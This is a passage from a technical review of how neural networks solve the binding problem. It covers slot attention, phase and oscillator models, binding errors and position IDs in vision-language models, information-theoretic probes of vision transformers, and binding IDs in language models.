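a(i, j) = exp(M(i, j)) / Σ_l exp(M(i, l)),

with the sum taken over all the slots.

In slot attention, the attention weights for each input position sum to 1 across the slots, so one slot can take a larger share of a position only if the others take less. In a transformer head, each query's weights instead sum to 1 across the positions it can read from, so two queries can both take most of their input from the same position.

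Suppose the red square's place scores 3 with slot A and 2 with slot B, while the blue circle's place scores 0 with A and 1 with B. The table gives the fraction of each slot's input that comes from the red square.

| Sum taken over | Slot A | Slot B |
|---|---|---|
| Places, as in a transformer | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| Slots | 0.73 | 0.27 |

Slot B matches the red square better than it matches the blue circle, but slot A matches the red square better than B does. The competition therefore leaves B with mostly the blue circle.

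Each slot then receives a weighted average of the places assigned to it, and a small recurrent network combines this with the slot's previous contents. This makes the slot resemble its object more closely, so the next round of assignments is more decisive. Locatello and colleagues used three rounds in training. Because the slots start with random values, it isn't fixed in advance which slot will take which object.

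The network can learn this without being told what the objects are. A decoder turns each slot into a picture and a mask that marks which pixels the picture should contribute, then combines the pictures. Training reduces the difference between the combined picture and the original image. Researchers compare the masks with the true objects using the adjusted Rand index (ARI), which is 0 for chance and 100 for a perfect grouping.

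Slot attention scored 98.8 on computer-rendered scenes of up to six plain solids from the CLEVR dataset, compared with 60.4 when a conventional network produced the slots instead. Slot attention still scored 98.5 in greyscale, so it was not simply sorting pixels by colour.

### Phases and rotating features

The main alternative keeps a single set of feature units and attaches a binding label to each one, as von der Malsburg proposed for the brain. In *Neuronal Synchrony in Complex-Valued Deep Networks* (2013), Reichert and Serre replaced spike timing with complex numbers. The activity of a unit is

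z = m e^(iθ),

where the magnitude m shows how strongly a feature is present and the angle θ, called the phase, shows which object it belongs to. For a red square with a blue circle, the red and square units might have a phase of 0° and the blue and circle units 180°.

Later units can read the phases by adding their inputs. Two inputs of size 1 add up to 2 if their phases match and cancel if they are opposite. To stop another object's features from acting like inhibition, these networks average that result with the total that ignores phase:

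output = ½ |Σ w_j z_j| + ½ Σ w_j |z_j|.

This is the value before the activation function, excluding any bias. For a unit with a weight of 1 from both red and square, the value is 2 when they belong to the same object and 1 when they belong to different objects. Shadlen and Movshon had asked which neurons in the brain would read a timing label. In these networks every later unit reads it, because the designers built that step into the arithmetic. Their other objection still partly applies, since a unit that responds this way to red and square is partly a "red square" unit.

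Reichert and Serre added phases to a trained network. *Complex-Valued Autoencoders for Object Discovery* (2022) also used phases during training, and features of the same object came to share a phase. But the method handled only greyscale images with up to three simple shapes. A contrastive version, in *Contrastive Training of Complex-Valued Autoencoders for Object Discovery* (2023), worked on simple colour images but still performed worse than the best slot models.

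A circle has room for only a few well-separated phases, so *Rotating Features for Object Discovery* (Löwe, Lippe and colleagues, 2023) replaced each complex number with an n-dimensional vector. The vector's length represents the feature's presence, and its direction represents which object the feature belongs to. The network separated four shapes poorly with two dimensions and perfectly with six or more. With ten dimensions, it scored 95.9 on images of ten shapes.

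Those ten shapes each had a different colour and depth, which made them as easy as possible to tell apart. When Löwe and colleagues coloured shapes at random from a larger palette, the network tended to group different shapes of the same colour. Adding depth information solved this, so the label had enough capacity, but the network needed better cues about which features should share it.

### Oscillating units

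Miyato, Löwe and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Kuramoto Oscillatory Neurons*, built a synchronizing process into the network. They based it on the Kuramoto model, which describes how coupled oscillators fall into step, like Huygens's clocks:

dθ_i/dt = ω_i + Σ_j J_ij sin(θ_j − θ_i).

Here ω_i is the natural speed of oscillator i. A positive connection J_ij turns oscillator i towards the phase of oscillator j, and a negative one turns it away.

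In their network, known as AKOrN, each oscillator is a vector x_i of length 1. The network updates it in steps:

Δx_i = Ω_i x_i + Proj(c_i + Σ_j J_ij x_j), and then x_i ← (x_i + γ Δx_i) / ‖x_i + γ Δx_i‖.

The first term rotates the oscillator on its own. The input c_i, which comes from the image or the previous layer, pulls it towards a direction, and the connections J_ij add the influence of other oscillators. Proj keeps only the part of this combined pull that turns x_i. The step size is γ, and the division returns the vector to length 1.

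After several steps, a readout computes the lengths m_k = ‖Σ_i U_ki x_i‖ and uses them to produce the next layer's input. U contains learned weights. With weights of 1, two aligned oscillators give a length of 2, two perpendicular ones give about 1.41, and two opposite ones give 0. The next layer's input therefore depends on how the oscillators' directions relate to one another.

On CLEVRTex, a version of CLEVR with textured objects and backgrounds, AKOrN scored 88.5, compared with 62.4 for the original slot attention and 92.9 for the best slot-based method. AKOrN did better than a similar network without oscillators on every synthetic dataset that Miyato and colleagues tried.

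This design no longer cleanly separates magnitude from label. Because an oscillator's length is fixed, it cannot indicate whether a feature is present, so the oscillator's direction has to encode other information as well as the grouping. Miyato and colleagues found the objects by clustering the readout's features, not the oscillators. In *Binding threshold units with artificial oscillatory neurons*, Fanaskov and Oseledets (2025) propose a theoretical remedy that couples the oscillators to ordinary units, which would represent intensity.

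### From simple shapes to photographs

All these designs show their limits on photographs. The table gives results on Pascal VOC, a collection of everyday photographs. Researchers match each true object with the predicted region that overlaps it best, then divide the area the two share by the total area they cover. The score is the average of these ratios, on a scale from 0 to 100. DINO is a vision transformer pretrained on a large set of unlabeled images.

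| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Slot attention | 22.2 |
| Dividing the image into rectangles | 24.7 |
| Rotating features | 28.2 |
| Simple clustering of DINO's features | 36.3 |
| Rotating features applied to DINO | 40.7 |
| Slot attention applied to DINO | 44.0 |
| AKOrN | 52.0 |

Slot attention on its own scored worse than dividing the image into rectangles. It improved greatly with DINO's features, but simple clustering of those features already scored 36.3, so much of the separation between objects was already present in the features. AKOrN, which learned its own features from a large image collection, scored highest on this dataset, although differences in training make the comparison rough. On COCO, a second photographic dataset, it scored 31.3, below the slot-based method SPOT at 35.0.

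In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) showed that general-purpose segmentation models outline the objects in an image much better than slot methods do. On synthetic scenes with 11 to 23 realistic objects, the best slot method they tested scored 29.9, while two segmentation models scored 63.8 and 69.7. A system can use such a model to cut out each object and encode it separately, so that features of different objects never mix.

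Rubinstein and colleagues also found little evidence that object-based representations improve learning efficiency. This is a problem for Greff and colleagues' larger argument that separating objects is a step towards better generalization. Separating objects did help classifiers ignore misleading backgrounds in Rubinstein and colleagues' tests, provided the system could pick out the relevant object, which remained difficult.

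Some of the original limits persist in the newest work. A network with slot attention needs a preset number of slots. *Object-Centric Differentiable Logic Networks for Abstract Visual Reasoning* (2026) removes slots that receive almost no attention, which helps only when there are too many. *From Cortical Synchronous Rhythm to Brain Inspired Learning Mechanism* (2026) still demonstrates binding by synchrony on artificial squares and nested shapes. *Kuramoto Attention* (2026) brings oscillator dynamics to language modelling, but a language-modelling score does not measure binding.

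### Whether the network uses the label

These designs appeal to interpretability researchers because the researchers know where to look for the binding. *More Structure, Not More Capacity* (2026) applies slot attention to a robot's camera images, dividing each view into 196 patches and assigning them to seven slots. In one example, one slot covered 122 patches of table background, while others covered a cube, the goal marker and the robot's arm. Ordinary language models have no component dedicated to binding, and *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) suggests that one of these models resolves its bindings mainly when it retrieves an answer.

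Even when a network is designed to store binding labels in a known place, the labels may be wrong or the network may not use them. Löwe and colleagues trained a rotating-features network to reconstruct an image and name the objects in it. They then used the directions of the features to match each name to its pixels. With a handwritten digit and one shape, the overlap between the matched and true regions was 0.785, compared with 0.393 when names were assigned at random. With a digit and two shapes, the overlap fell to 0.230, slightly below the random result of 0.265. The network still named the objects with 99.1% accuracy and separated them well in its output, but the directions in its middle layer no longer reliably linked the names to the objects.

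Löwe and colleagues also removed the rule that makes units sensitive to direction. On the four-shape images, the ARI fell from 98.7 to 5.9. This shows that the network needs the rule to learn the labels, but not that a trained network depends on those labels for some further task.

In some designs, the wiring guarantees that later processing depends on which units fire together. *Dance of SNN and ANN* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2022) combines spiking units with a network that has learned to reconstruct single objects. Coincidence detectors between the two pass on only pixels whose units fired within a few time steps of each other, and feedback strengthens the pixels that fit a familiar object. As a result, the units for different objects fire at different times. On black-and-white images, agreement with the true grouping ranged from 96.5 out of 100 for bars to 53.3 for mixtures of digits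 and shapes. Zheng and colleagues measured the grouping by clustering the spikes outside the network, and did not test whether it improved a later decision.

*Enhancing deep neural networks through complex-valued representations and Kuramoto synchronization dynamics* (Muzellec, Alamia and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to showing that later layers use phase. The paper's network, KomplexNet, has to name two handwritten digits in one image. Its first layer starts with random phases and synchronizes them over several steps, and the later layers give an answer at each step. KomplexNet started out less accurate than an equivalent network without phases but overtook it after seven steps. On noisy images or overlapping digits, its final advantage was 10 to 15%.

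In the version without feedback, the image, the weights and the first layer's magnitudes stay the same from step to step. Only the phases change, so the later layers must be using them. But the network was small, and Muzellec and colleagues trained the phases with masks that showed which pixels belonged to which digit. The network also only had to identify which digits were present, so it could answer correctly without reporting a pairing.

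Synchrony can also have little to do with binding. In *Nonlinear Dynamical Systems as Scalable and Efficient Physical Neural Networks* (2026), oscillators trained to classify single digits became less synchronized as they computed an answer. Running them longer, until their synchrony settled, did not change performance. With only one digit in view, the network does not need to work out which features belong to which object, so a researcher who treated synchrony as an object label would misread it.

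The BAIZ Team's *Abductive World Modeling via Causal Representation Learning* (2026) reports a direct intervention on the slots of a video model. Masking the slot for the relevant object reduced accuracy from 0.7175 to 0.6325, while masking an irrelevant slot reduced it only to 0.7088. The later stages therefore depend on what the relevant slot contains. Unlike the slots in the original slot attention, these were trained with object-level supervision. Masking a slot also removes all of an object's features at once. A test of how features are paired would swap a single feature, such as colour, between two slots and check whether the answer changed to match. None of these experiments did that, or swapped the phases of two features in a trained network.

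Even a reliable object label doesn't specify the object's role in a relation. The BAIZ Team's model also represents relations such as collisions, using the sum of two objects' vectors and the absolute difference between them. Both stay the same when the objects are swapped, so the model can tell which object struck the other only if the objects' own vectors, or a side path from an earlier stage, already contain that information.

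## How vision models bind and confuse objects

Most vision-language models, which take images as well as text, have no slots or phases. A vision transformer turns the image into one vector per patch, and a language model processes those vectors much as it processes words. Any ability to bind has to come from training. These models describe ordinary photographs well, but they mix up objects in some displays, as people do when they see a display too briefly.

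### Errors that grow with shared features

In *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024) gave Treisman's search tasks to four leading models of the time: GPT-4v, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.5. Each image had 4 to 50 distractors, and half also contained a target. When the target was a green circle among red circles, every model was always right. When it was a green L among red Ls and green Ts, accuracy was about 90% with five objects and dropped substantially as the number grew.

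A list of the features present in the image is enough for the first task, because green appears only when the target does. In the second task, green and L both appear whether or not the target is present, so the model must represent whether a single object is both green and an L.

In another experiment, Campbell and colleagues varied how many chances models had to mispair features. They counted "feature triplets", sets of three objects in which one pair shares one feature and another pair shares a different one. For example, a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle form a triplet, and a model that mixes up their features could report a yellow X that isn't there. When the models described scenes of 8 to 15 objects, they made the most errors on the scenes with the most triplets.

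The models also counted accurately up to about five objects and much less accurately beyond that. They did worst when all the objects looked the same and best when each had its own colour and shape. Campbell and colleagues attribute this to binding too, but a model can't mispair the features of ten identical red squares. It only has to keep the squares apart, so this result is weaker evidence about binding.

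In a puzzle with three pairs of objects, GPT-4v reported all the features correctly 85% of the time when one image contained every pair, and 100% of the time when each pair had its own image. Claude Sonnet 3.5 scored 100% both ways, so at least one model could already handle six objects in a single image in 2024.

### Newer models

More recent results come mainly from small open models. *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (Chodavarapu, 2026) tested three models on questions with three possible answers, so guessing would score 33%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, LLaVA-OneVision-7B and InternVL3-8B scored 55 to 59% overall, but only 40 to 51% on objects' relative positions and 39 to 45% on counting.

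Chodavarapu also replaced the images with plain grey ones. Some questions looked like minimal pairs, such as whether the man was wearing the pants or the pants were wearing the man. Six models answered 66 to 95% of these correctly without the image, about as many as with it, so general knowledge was enough. Questions about an object's colour were a better test of vision, since the image raised the accuracy of three older models by 22 to 39 percentage points. In these questions, one wrong option was the colour of another object in the picture, so a model that chose it might have made a binding error.

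The strongest models of 2026 are far more capable than these. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (2026) compares a decade of image-description models and finds that recent multimodal ones seldom omit relevant objects or describe objects that aren't there, but neither mistake is a binding error. Huang, Li and colleagues propose a more direct test in *The Binding Problem in Vision Models*, using pairs of images that contain the same features in different combinations. Neither study repeats the search and triplet tasks on the strongest current models.

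### Positions as addresses

Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, studied how the model Qwen2-VL-7B keeps objects apart. They showed it a grid of coloured shapes with a caption that described all but one, and it had to describe the remaining object. At the last position of the caption, the residual stream first reflected that object's location, most clearly around layers 19 and 20. The object's colour and shape became clear only in layers 23 to 27. The model apparently works out the location and then uses it to retrieve the colour and shape. Assouel and colleagues call the location signal a position ID, by analogy with the binding IDs that language models use for text.

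The researchers used activation patching to find the attention heads involved. They ran the model on an image of objects A and B with a caption that had already described A, then ran it again with the two objects swapped. They copied the output of individual heads at the final token position from the second run into the first. Because B in the second run is where A was in the first, a head that carries B's location should make the model describe A again. Heads in layers 18 to 21 had this effect. A similar test, which changed the object but not its location, identified heads in layers 21 to 27 that retrieve the object's features.

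The strongest evidence comes from exchanging the addresses themselves. Suppose the key at each patch, which attention heads use to find it, is the sum of a content part c and a position part p:

k_A = c_A + p_A, and k_B = c_B + p_B.

Averaged over many images, the difference between the keys at the two places is roughly D = p_B − p_A, because the contents vary and cancel out. Assouel and colleagues added D to the keys at A and subtracted it from the keys at B:

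k_A′ ≈ c_A + p_B, and k_B′ ≈ c_B + p_A.

They then asked for the colour of the shape at A. A head that searches for address p_A now finds the patches of B and copies B's colour. The exchange succeeded 93 to 99% of the time in layers 21 to 28, and far less often in earlier layers. The test swaps only the binding signal, and the answer changes to match. Researchers had not run this kind of test on slots or phases.

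Position IDs also help explain the model's errors. The IDs were weaker when objects shared features. For those images, the researchers replaced the layer-18 vector at the final position with an average from images that had more distinct objects and the shape to be described in the same place.

| Grid | Distinct objects | Shared features | Shared features, vector replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
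| 4 × 4 | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.70 |

The replacement recovered about half of the lost accuracy. It effectively gave the model the right location, so in those cases the patches must still have contained the features, and the model had failed to find the right place. It is not known what caused the other half of the loss, or why shared features weaken position IDs.

### Attention to the wrong objects

In *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026) showed images of 50 coloured letters to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a later model in the same family. About a third of the distractors shared the target's colour, a third shared its shape and a third shared neither. The model attended mostly to distractors that shared the target's colour or shape.

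Haputhanthri and colleagues conclude that this interference causes binding errors, but here they only measured attention without changing it. Attending to similar objects is not necessarily a fault. In Wolfe's guided search model, people are also more likely to attend to distractors that share a feature with the target, but they check them one at a time, whereas a transformer head adds together everything it attends to.

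A simple calculation shows why this gets worse in larger displays. Suppose a head's score for each object is 1 for every feature it shares with the target, so the target scores 2 and each of n distractors scores 1. The target's share of the attention is

e² / (e² + n·e).

The target makes up 40% of the attention head's output with 4 distractors but only 5% with 49. The rest is a mixture of distractors, such as green Ts and red Ls, which contains both green and L whether or not there is a green L.

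The model's vectors for single objects also suggest that it reuses features. Haputhanthri and colleagues found that the similarities between these vectors had a correlation of 0.93 with the pattern expected from an idealized code that combines separate colours and shapes, and 0.63 with the pattern expected from one that represents each combination independently. A small component specific to each combination would hardly change the 0.93 correlation, so the comparison doesn't rule one out.

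### Pointing at one object at a time

Haputhanthri and colleagues tested a remedy that resembles the serial attention in Treisman's theory. The model learns to write each object's coordinates, then its shape and colour, before it answers. They first studied Molmo-7B, which its developers had already trained to point. In layer 19, the centre of the model's attention closely matched the coordinates it was writing. When the researchers replaced the attention pattern for one object with the pattern for another, the coordinates tended to change accordingly, so attention was driving the pointing. If the new pattern belonged to an object later in the sequence, the model continued from there and skipped the objects in between.

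They then trained copies of Qwen2.5-VL either to point first or to answer directly. In the search task, the training images contained at most one target. Both versions became nearly perfect on such images, but only the pointing version still worked on images with more than one target. Extra targets should have made the task easier, so the direct version had evidently learned something other than how to search.

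The counting results are less informative about binding. After training on images with at most ten objects, the direct version scored 0% on larger numbers, perhaps because it had never learned to answer "eleven". On photographs, pointing generalized better than answering directly, but both versions had trouble even with the numbers they had trained on.

Writing the coordinates before the description worked better than writing them after it or replacing them with dots, so the extra text alone doesn't account for the improvement. Training to point also reduced attention to distractors. The method required correct coordinates for thousands of training images, which would be hard to provide for every visual task.

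### Measuring pairings in bits

Errors alone can't show whether a model's vectors lack the pairings or the model fails to use them. In *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) offer a way to measure how much information about the pairings the vectors contain. They describe each scene with two lists of zeros and ones. The feature code F has an entry for every feature, and the object code O has an entry for every possible object. For the red-and-blue minimal pair, both scenes have F = (1, 1, 1, 1), but O is (1, 0, 0, 1) in one and (0, 1, 1, 0) in the other. O always determines F, but as this pair shows, scenes with the same F can have different values of O.

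Let Z be the model's representation of the scene. The entropy H(O) is the uncertainty about the object code in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty between two equally likely possibilities. H(O|Z) is the uncertainty that remains once Z is known. The information that Z carries about the objects is therefore

I(O; Z) = H(O) − H(O|Z).

Some of this only concerns which features are present. Subtracting that part leaves the binding information beyond features:

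I(O; Z|F) = I(O; Z) − I(F; Z) = [H(O) − H(O|Z)] − [H(F) − H(F|Z)].

If the two scenes of the minimal pair are the only possible ones and are equally likely, H(O) is 1 bit and H(F) is 0. A bag of features then has 0 bits of binding information, and any representation that distinguishes the scenes has 1 bit.

H(O|Z) is too complex to calculate directly for a real network, so Huang and colleagues estimate it by training probes to predict O from Z. A probe's average prediction loss, in bits, is at least H(O|Z), and equals it only if the probe is as good as possible. A weak object probe therefore makes the binding information look smaller than it is, while a weak feature probe makes it look larger because the formula then subtracts too little.

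For the main experiment, they generated images with 18 objects in six colours and six shapes, chosen from eight of each. Once the colours and shapes are known, there are about 8.06 billion possible sets of 18 objects that use all of them, so specifying how they are paired takes log₂(8.06 billion) = 32.9 bits. The model was DINOv2-Large, a newer version of DINO, which produces a vector for each image patch, called a spatial token, and a summary token for the whole image.

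| Input to the probe | Probe | Remaining uncertainty H(O\|Z), bits | Binding information beyond features, bits | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary token | Linear | 34.2 | 0.3 | 0.8% |
| Summary token | Quadratic | 22.0 | 12.5 | 37.9% |
| Summary token | Four-layer network | 20.6 | 13.9 | 42.4% |
| All spatial tokens | Attention, then quadratic | 3.1 | 31.0 | 94.1% |

In the first row, for example, H(O) is 39.9 bits, so the linear probe recovers 39.9 − 34.2 = 5.7 bits about the objects. Features account for 5.4 of them, leaving 0.3 bits unaccounted for.

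### Why the choice of probe matters

The four-layer network recovers more than 40% of the pairings from the summary token's vectors. A researcher who used only the linear probe on the same vectors would conclude that the token is practically a bag of features.

A linear probe can miss information completely. For example, suppose a representation consists of two numbers, a label for red and a label for square, each either 1 or −1. Red and square belong to the same object if the labels match.

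| Labels | Same object? | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | Yes | 1 |
| −1, −1 | Yes | 1 |
| 1, −1 | No | −1 |
| −1, 1 | No | −1 |

No weighted sum of the labels separates the first two rows from the last two, but the product of the labels does. A quadratic probe can multiply parts of the vector, so it can read a code like this one.

DINOv2's summary token seems to have some structure of this kind. Huang and colleagues built a quadratic probe that multiplies a colour reading by a shape reading, using the same red reading for every red object and the same square reading for every square. This restriction raised the loss by only 2.4 bits, so much of what the quadratic probe finds follows a general rule, like a tensor product, and doesn't need separate weights for each of the 64 possible objects.

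The rise to 94.1% reflects a change in the input as well as the probe. The attention probe learns a query for each possible object, uses it to weight the spatial tokens, and applies a quadratic readout to their weighted average. When the object is in the image, the largest weight almost always falls on its patch. Because the objects don't overlap, a patch on the red square contains information about red and square and little about other objects. The probe can use this separation to do much of the binding itself.

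By this measure, the pixels of the original image contain all 32.9 bits, and no layer of the network can add any. A high score for the spatial tokens shows that they retain this information, but not that the network has combined the features into objects.

The appropriate probe depends on what will read the representation. A language model that receives the spatial tokens has attention heads, so it can in principle select patches as the attention probe does. A system that receives only a summary vector and takes its dot product with a caption's vector can only read it linearly. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their probes measure decodable information, which the model may not use or even be able to access.

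Their measure does change with conditions that should make binding harder or easier. In further tests, they combined the summary token with an average of the spatial tokens. The share of binding information in DINOv2 fell from 58.7% to 45.0% as objects hid more of one another. In CLIP, it rose from 47.7% to 56.4% when the images had a higher resolution.

### Which patches belong together

Larger objects cover many patches, so a model also has to represent which patches belong to the same object. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, tested for this with a probe that compares the vectors x and y of two patches:

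P(same object) = σ(xᵀW₁ᵀW₂y + b),

where σ converts the result into a probability. W₁ and W₂ project the patches into a smaller space, and the dot product there measures how well they match.

Always answering "different" would be right 72.6% of the time. The probe reached 90.2% on DINOv2-Large, 84.2% on a transformer trained to classify images and 82.9% on CLIP, but only 76.3% on MAE, a model trained to fill in hidden patches. It made 64% fewer errors than that baseline on DINOv2 but only 14% fewer on MAE. The architectures are similar, so the ability must depend on what the models learned to do.

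The signal also distinguishes objects of the same kind. In a test image with two identical red cars, the middle layers separated one car from the other, while the later layers increasingly grouped all the red cars together. Information about position also declined there, which suggests that the model uses location to tell identical objects apart and then discards it.

Still, the signal has a limited range. *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* (Singal, 2026) reports that two patches of the same object are less likely to register as belonging together the farther apart they are, although the probability levels off above zero. The signal is also weaker on large objects and between objects of the same class. Singal interprets the signal as local coherence, which fits these findings better than a label shared by the whole object.

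That coherence comes partly from continuous contours. In *I Walk the Line*, Tartaglini and Lepori (2026) generated images with two identical blobs, so colour and shape could not show which patches belonged together. They then rotated or rearranged the patches to break the outlines. Probes usually did better on the intact blobs but were still far above chance on the scrambled ones, so continuity is only one of several cues.

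To find heads that follow contours, they moved one patch of an outline in and out of alignment with its neighbours. As a control, they rotated the patch so that its pixels stayed the same but the contour broke. Some heads attended much more strongly from the neighbouring patches when the contour was continuous. Most of these heads were in the first four layers, and similar ones appeared in models with different training. In Singer's account, learned connections between cortical columns play a similar role by linking neurons that respond to aligned edges.

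Disabling the five heads most sensitive to continuity usually reduced the same-object probe's accuracy more for intact blobs than for scrambled ones. This is evidence that these heads help form the same-object signal. However, the main comparison uses the layer where each model showed the most selective effect, which tends to exaggerate the effect's size. The experiment also measured the probe's accuracy, not the model's behaviour.

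Li and colleagues came closer to testing whether the model uses the signal. They shuffled the part of each vector that their probe relied on among the patches of an image. A score for separating individual objects fell from 35.1 to 28.2, and DINOv2's training loss rose from 0.618 to 0.675. Supplying the correct grouping raised the score to 37.0. But the shuffled part may also contain position or class information, and losing that could have the same effects. In the middle layers, the same-object signal had a correlation of only 0.16 to 0.20 with attention weights, which is weak support for the claim that it guides attention. Li and colleagues say they haven't established a causal link between binding and performance on later tasks.

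### Binding in a single vector

CLIP turns a whole image into one vector and a caption into another, then compares them. It recognizes colours and shapes well, but given an image of a red square and a blue circle, it often fails to prefer the correct caption to one with the colours swapped. Yet linear probes can recover the correct objects from either vector. *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh, 2026) tries to explain this discrepancy.

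They found that the vector for a scene with two objects is roughly the sum of a vector for each object. In one set of images, these sums explained 84% of the variation between scenes, while sums of vectors for single features explained 71%. When they subtracted one object's vector from a scene's vector and added another's, the result behaved like the vector for a scene with the second object in place of the first.

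The vector for a red square can be written as

u(red square) = u(red) + u(square) + e(red square),

where e is whatever is specific to the combination. When the vectors for two objects are added, the single features contribute the same total to both scenes of the minimal pair. Only the e terms distinguish them. When Uselis and colleagues subtracted the single-feature parts from CLIP's image vectors, probes could still identify objects with 85% accuracy but features with only 5%. Subtracting the complete object vectors reduced both to 2% or less.

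The caption's vector has its own e terms, which come from a separate text encoder. If the two encoders have learned unrelated e terms for "red square", comparing the vectors won't give the right caption a higher score, even though each vector contains the pairing.

Uselis and colleagues argue that this happens because CLIP learns combinations case by case. They trained small networks to predict CLIP's scene vectors from lists of the objects' features, then tested the networks on objects left out of training. With enough training data, the predicted vectors contained the right features more than 80% of the time. For the image encoder, the predicted vectors identified the right objects at most 20% of the time. The networks found no general rule that predicts e for a new combination.

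Models can learn such a rule. Uselis and colleagues trained similar models from scratch on artificial scenes, and the models learned to recognize objects they had never seen. With 400 possible objects, training had to cover about half of them for this to work. With 125,000, accuracy rose from below chance to nearly perfect as coverage increased from 30% to 40%. Formulas that only added features couldn't reproduce these models' behaviour, but formulas that also multiplied them could. Across about 500 models, those that generalized better also fit a multiplicative formula better. Two encoders that learn such a rule are more likely to agree about a new combination than two that memorize examples.

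In scenes with two objects, linear probes identified the objects with 96% accuracy from CLIP's image vectors, but also with 71% accuracy from the vectors of a network with random weights, so only part of a probe's success may come from what the model has learned. Linear probes also did well on two-object scenes when given vectors made by adding up DINOv2's object vectors, but they found almost no pairings in DINOv2's summary token when there were 18 objects. A probe's success on simple scenes therefore doesn't reliably predict its success on crowded ones.

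### Missing or unused information

Much of the problem in CLIP is a failure to use information that the image vector contains. Probes can read the pairing from the vector even when comparing it with captions doesn't identify the pairing. In crowded scenes, some of the information is probably lost as well. Even the four-layer network failed to find 58% of the pairings in DINOv2's summary token, although a better probe might find some of them.

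Vision-language models that read the spatial tokens start with much more information. The clearest evidence that one of these models fails to use it comes from Assouel and colleagues, who changed a vector at the end of the caption and left the image patches alone. This repair recovered about half of the accuracy lost to shared features, so in at least those cases the patches already contained the necessary information.

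The benefits of pointing and of splitting images are harder to interpret. Haputhanthri and colleagues trained all of their models' weights, so the training may have improved the image vectors as well as the search. Splitting an image may also provide more patches, and so more information, for each object.

A more decisive experiment would measure the pairings and the errors in the same model. Huang and colleagues measured information in vision transformers that don't answer questions, while Assouel and colleagues studied answers without measuring the information in the patches. Researchers could apply an attention probe to the patches of images that a vision-language model describes wrongly. If the probe recovered the right pairing, the fault would lie in later processing. If even a strong probe failed on those images but succeeded on similar ones described correctly, the information had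 probably been lost before the language model could use it.

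## How language models track which attribute belongs to which entity

To answer a question about "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie", a language model has to match Pete with jam and Ann with pie. Researchers call Pete and Ann entities, and jam and pie their attributes. The original sentence forms a minimal pair with "Pete loves pie, Ann loves jam", which has the same words but swaps the attributes. Each word has its own vector, as each patch of an image does, and the model has to find the right vector when it reaches the question.

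### Binding IDs

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that a language model labels each pair. It adds one vector to the entity and a corresponding vector to the attribute, which lets it match them later. They called this label a binding ID, and Assouel and colleagues later named the position IDs in Qwen2-VL after it. For pair number k in a text,

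entity vector = f_E(entity) + b_E(k), and attribute vector = f_A(attribute) + b_A(k).

In the running example, "Pete" and "jam" have label 1, and "Ann" and "pie" have label 2. To answer a question about Ann, the model looks up the attribute with label 2.

Feng and Steinhardt tested this mainly on LLaMA-30b, using texts about two people who live in the capitals of two countries. Applied to Pete and Ann, their main experiment has three steps:

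1. Run the model on many texts with different names and foods, and average its vectors at the first food and at the second. The foods vary, so their own contributions cancel out, and the difference between the averages is roughly Δ = b_A(2) − b_A(1).
2. Run the model on "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie". Add Δ to the vector at "jam" and subtract it from the vector at "pie", leaving the other words' vectors as they were. The vector at "jam" is now f_A(jam) + b_A(2), and the one at "pie" is f_A(pie) + b_A(1).
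3. Ask what Pete loves. A model that matches labels will answer "pie".

The table shows how often the model's answer agreed with the original text.

| Labels exchanged | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Attributes only | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Entities only | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Swapping the labels on only the people or only the attributes made the model give the other person's answer almost every time. Swapping both sets restored the original answers, because the first person and the first attribute then shared label 2. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. The experiment changes the pairing without changing the words, so it is strong evidence that the model uses these labels.

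The labels work only because the words stay in separate vectors. If a later stage added up the vectors for Pete, Ann, jam and pie, the total would contain the same four words and the same four labels whether Pete was paired with jam or with pie. To recover the pairing, the model has to compare the vectors individually, which attention heads can do.

Labels also have to differ enough from one another. In LLaMA-13b, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the original labels with new ones made by combining known labels in different proportions. Most combinations worked, but accuracy fell to about 50%, the level of guessing, when the two labels were close together. Labels also transferred between tasks. On texts with three people, where guessing gives 33% accuracy, the task's own labels gave 88%, labels from texts about fruit gave 80%, and labels from texts about coloured shapes gave 71%. One question-answering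 task relied on a different mechanism, but the labelling mechanism was general enough for researchers to build probes on it that read whole propositions.

In another test, Feng and Steinhardt altered the model's position encoding so that the two names appeared to have swapped places. The answers barely changed, so the model was using the label rather than the word's location. However, later work found that the label itself often stands for "first" or "second".

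### Pointers and addresses

*Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces how such labels move through Llama-3-70B-Instruct. In the paper's stories, two characters each fill a container with a drink, and the model has to say what one of them believes a container holds. The paper identifies labels that represent the order in which characters, containers and drinks appear.

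The model uses these labels in what Prakash and colleagues call a lookback. It copies a label to two places. It stores one copy, the address, at an earlier word, next to information it may need later (the payload). It puts the other copy, the pointer, at the position where it will answer. An attention head then compares the pointer with the addresses and copies the payload stored next to the matching address.

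For "What does Pete love?", the first lookback would use the pointer "first person" to retrieve the payload "first food". A second lookback would use "first food" as a pointer to retrieve "jam". Interventions on the drink stories located these stages in different layers.

| Layers | Information |
|---|---|
| 20–34 | Order labels at the characters and containers |
| 33–38 | Copies of those labels at the drinks, with each drink's own order label |
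| 34–52 | The right drink's order label at the final token |
| After 56 | The drink itself at the final token |

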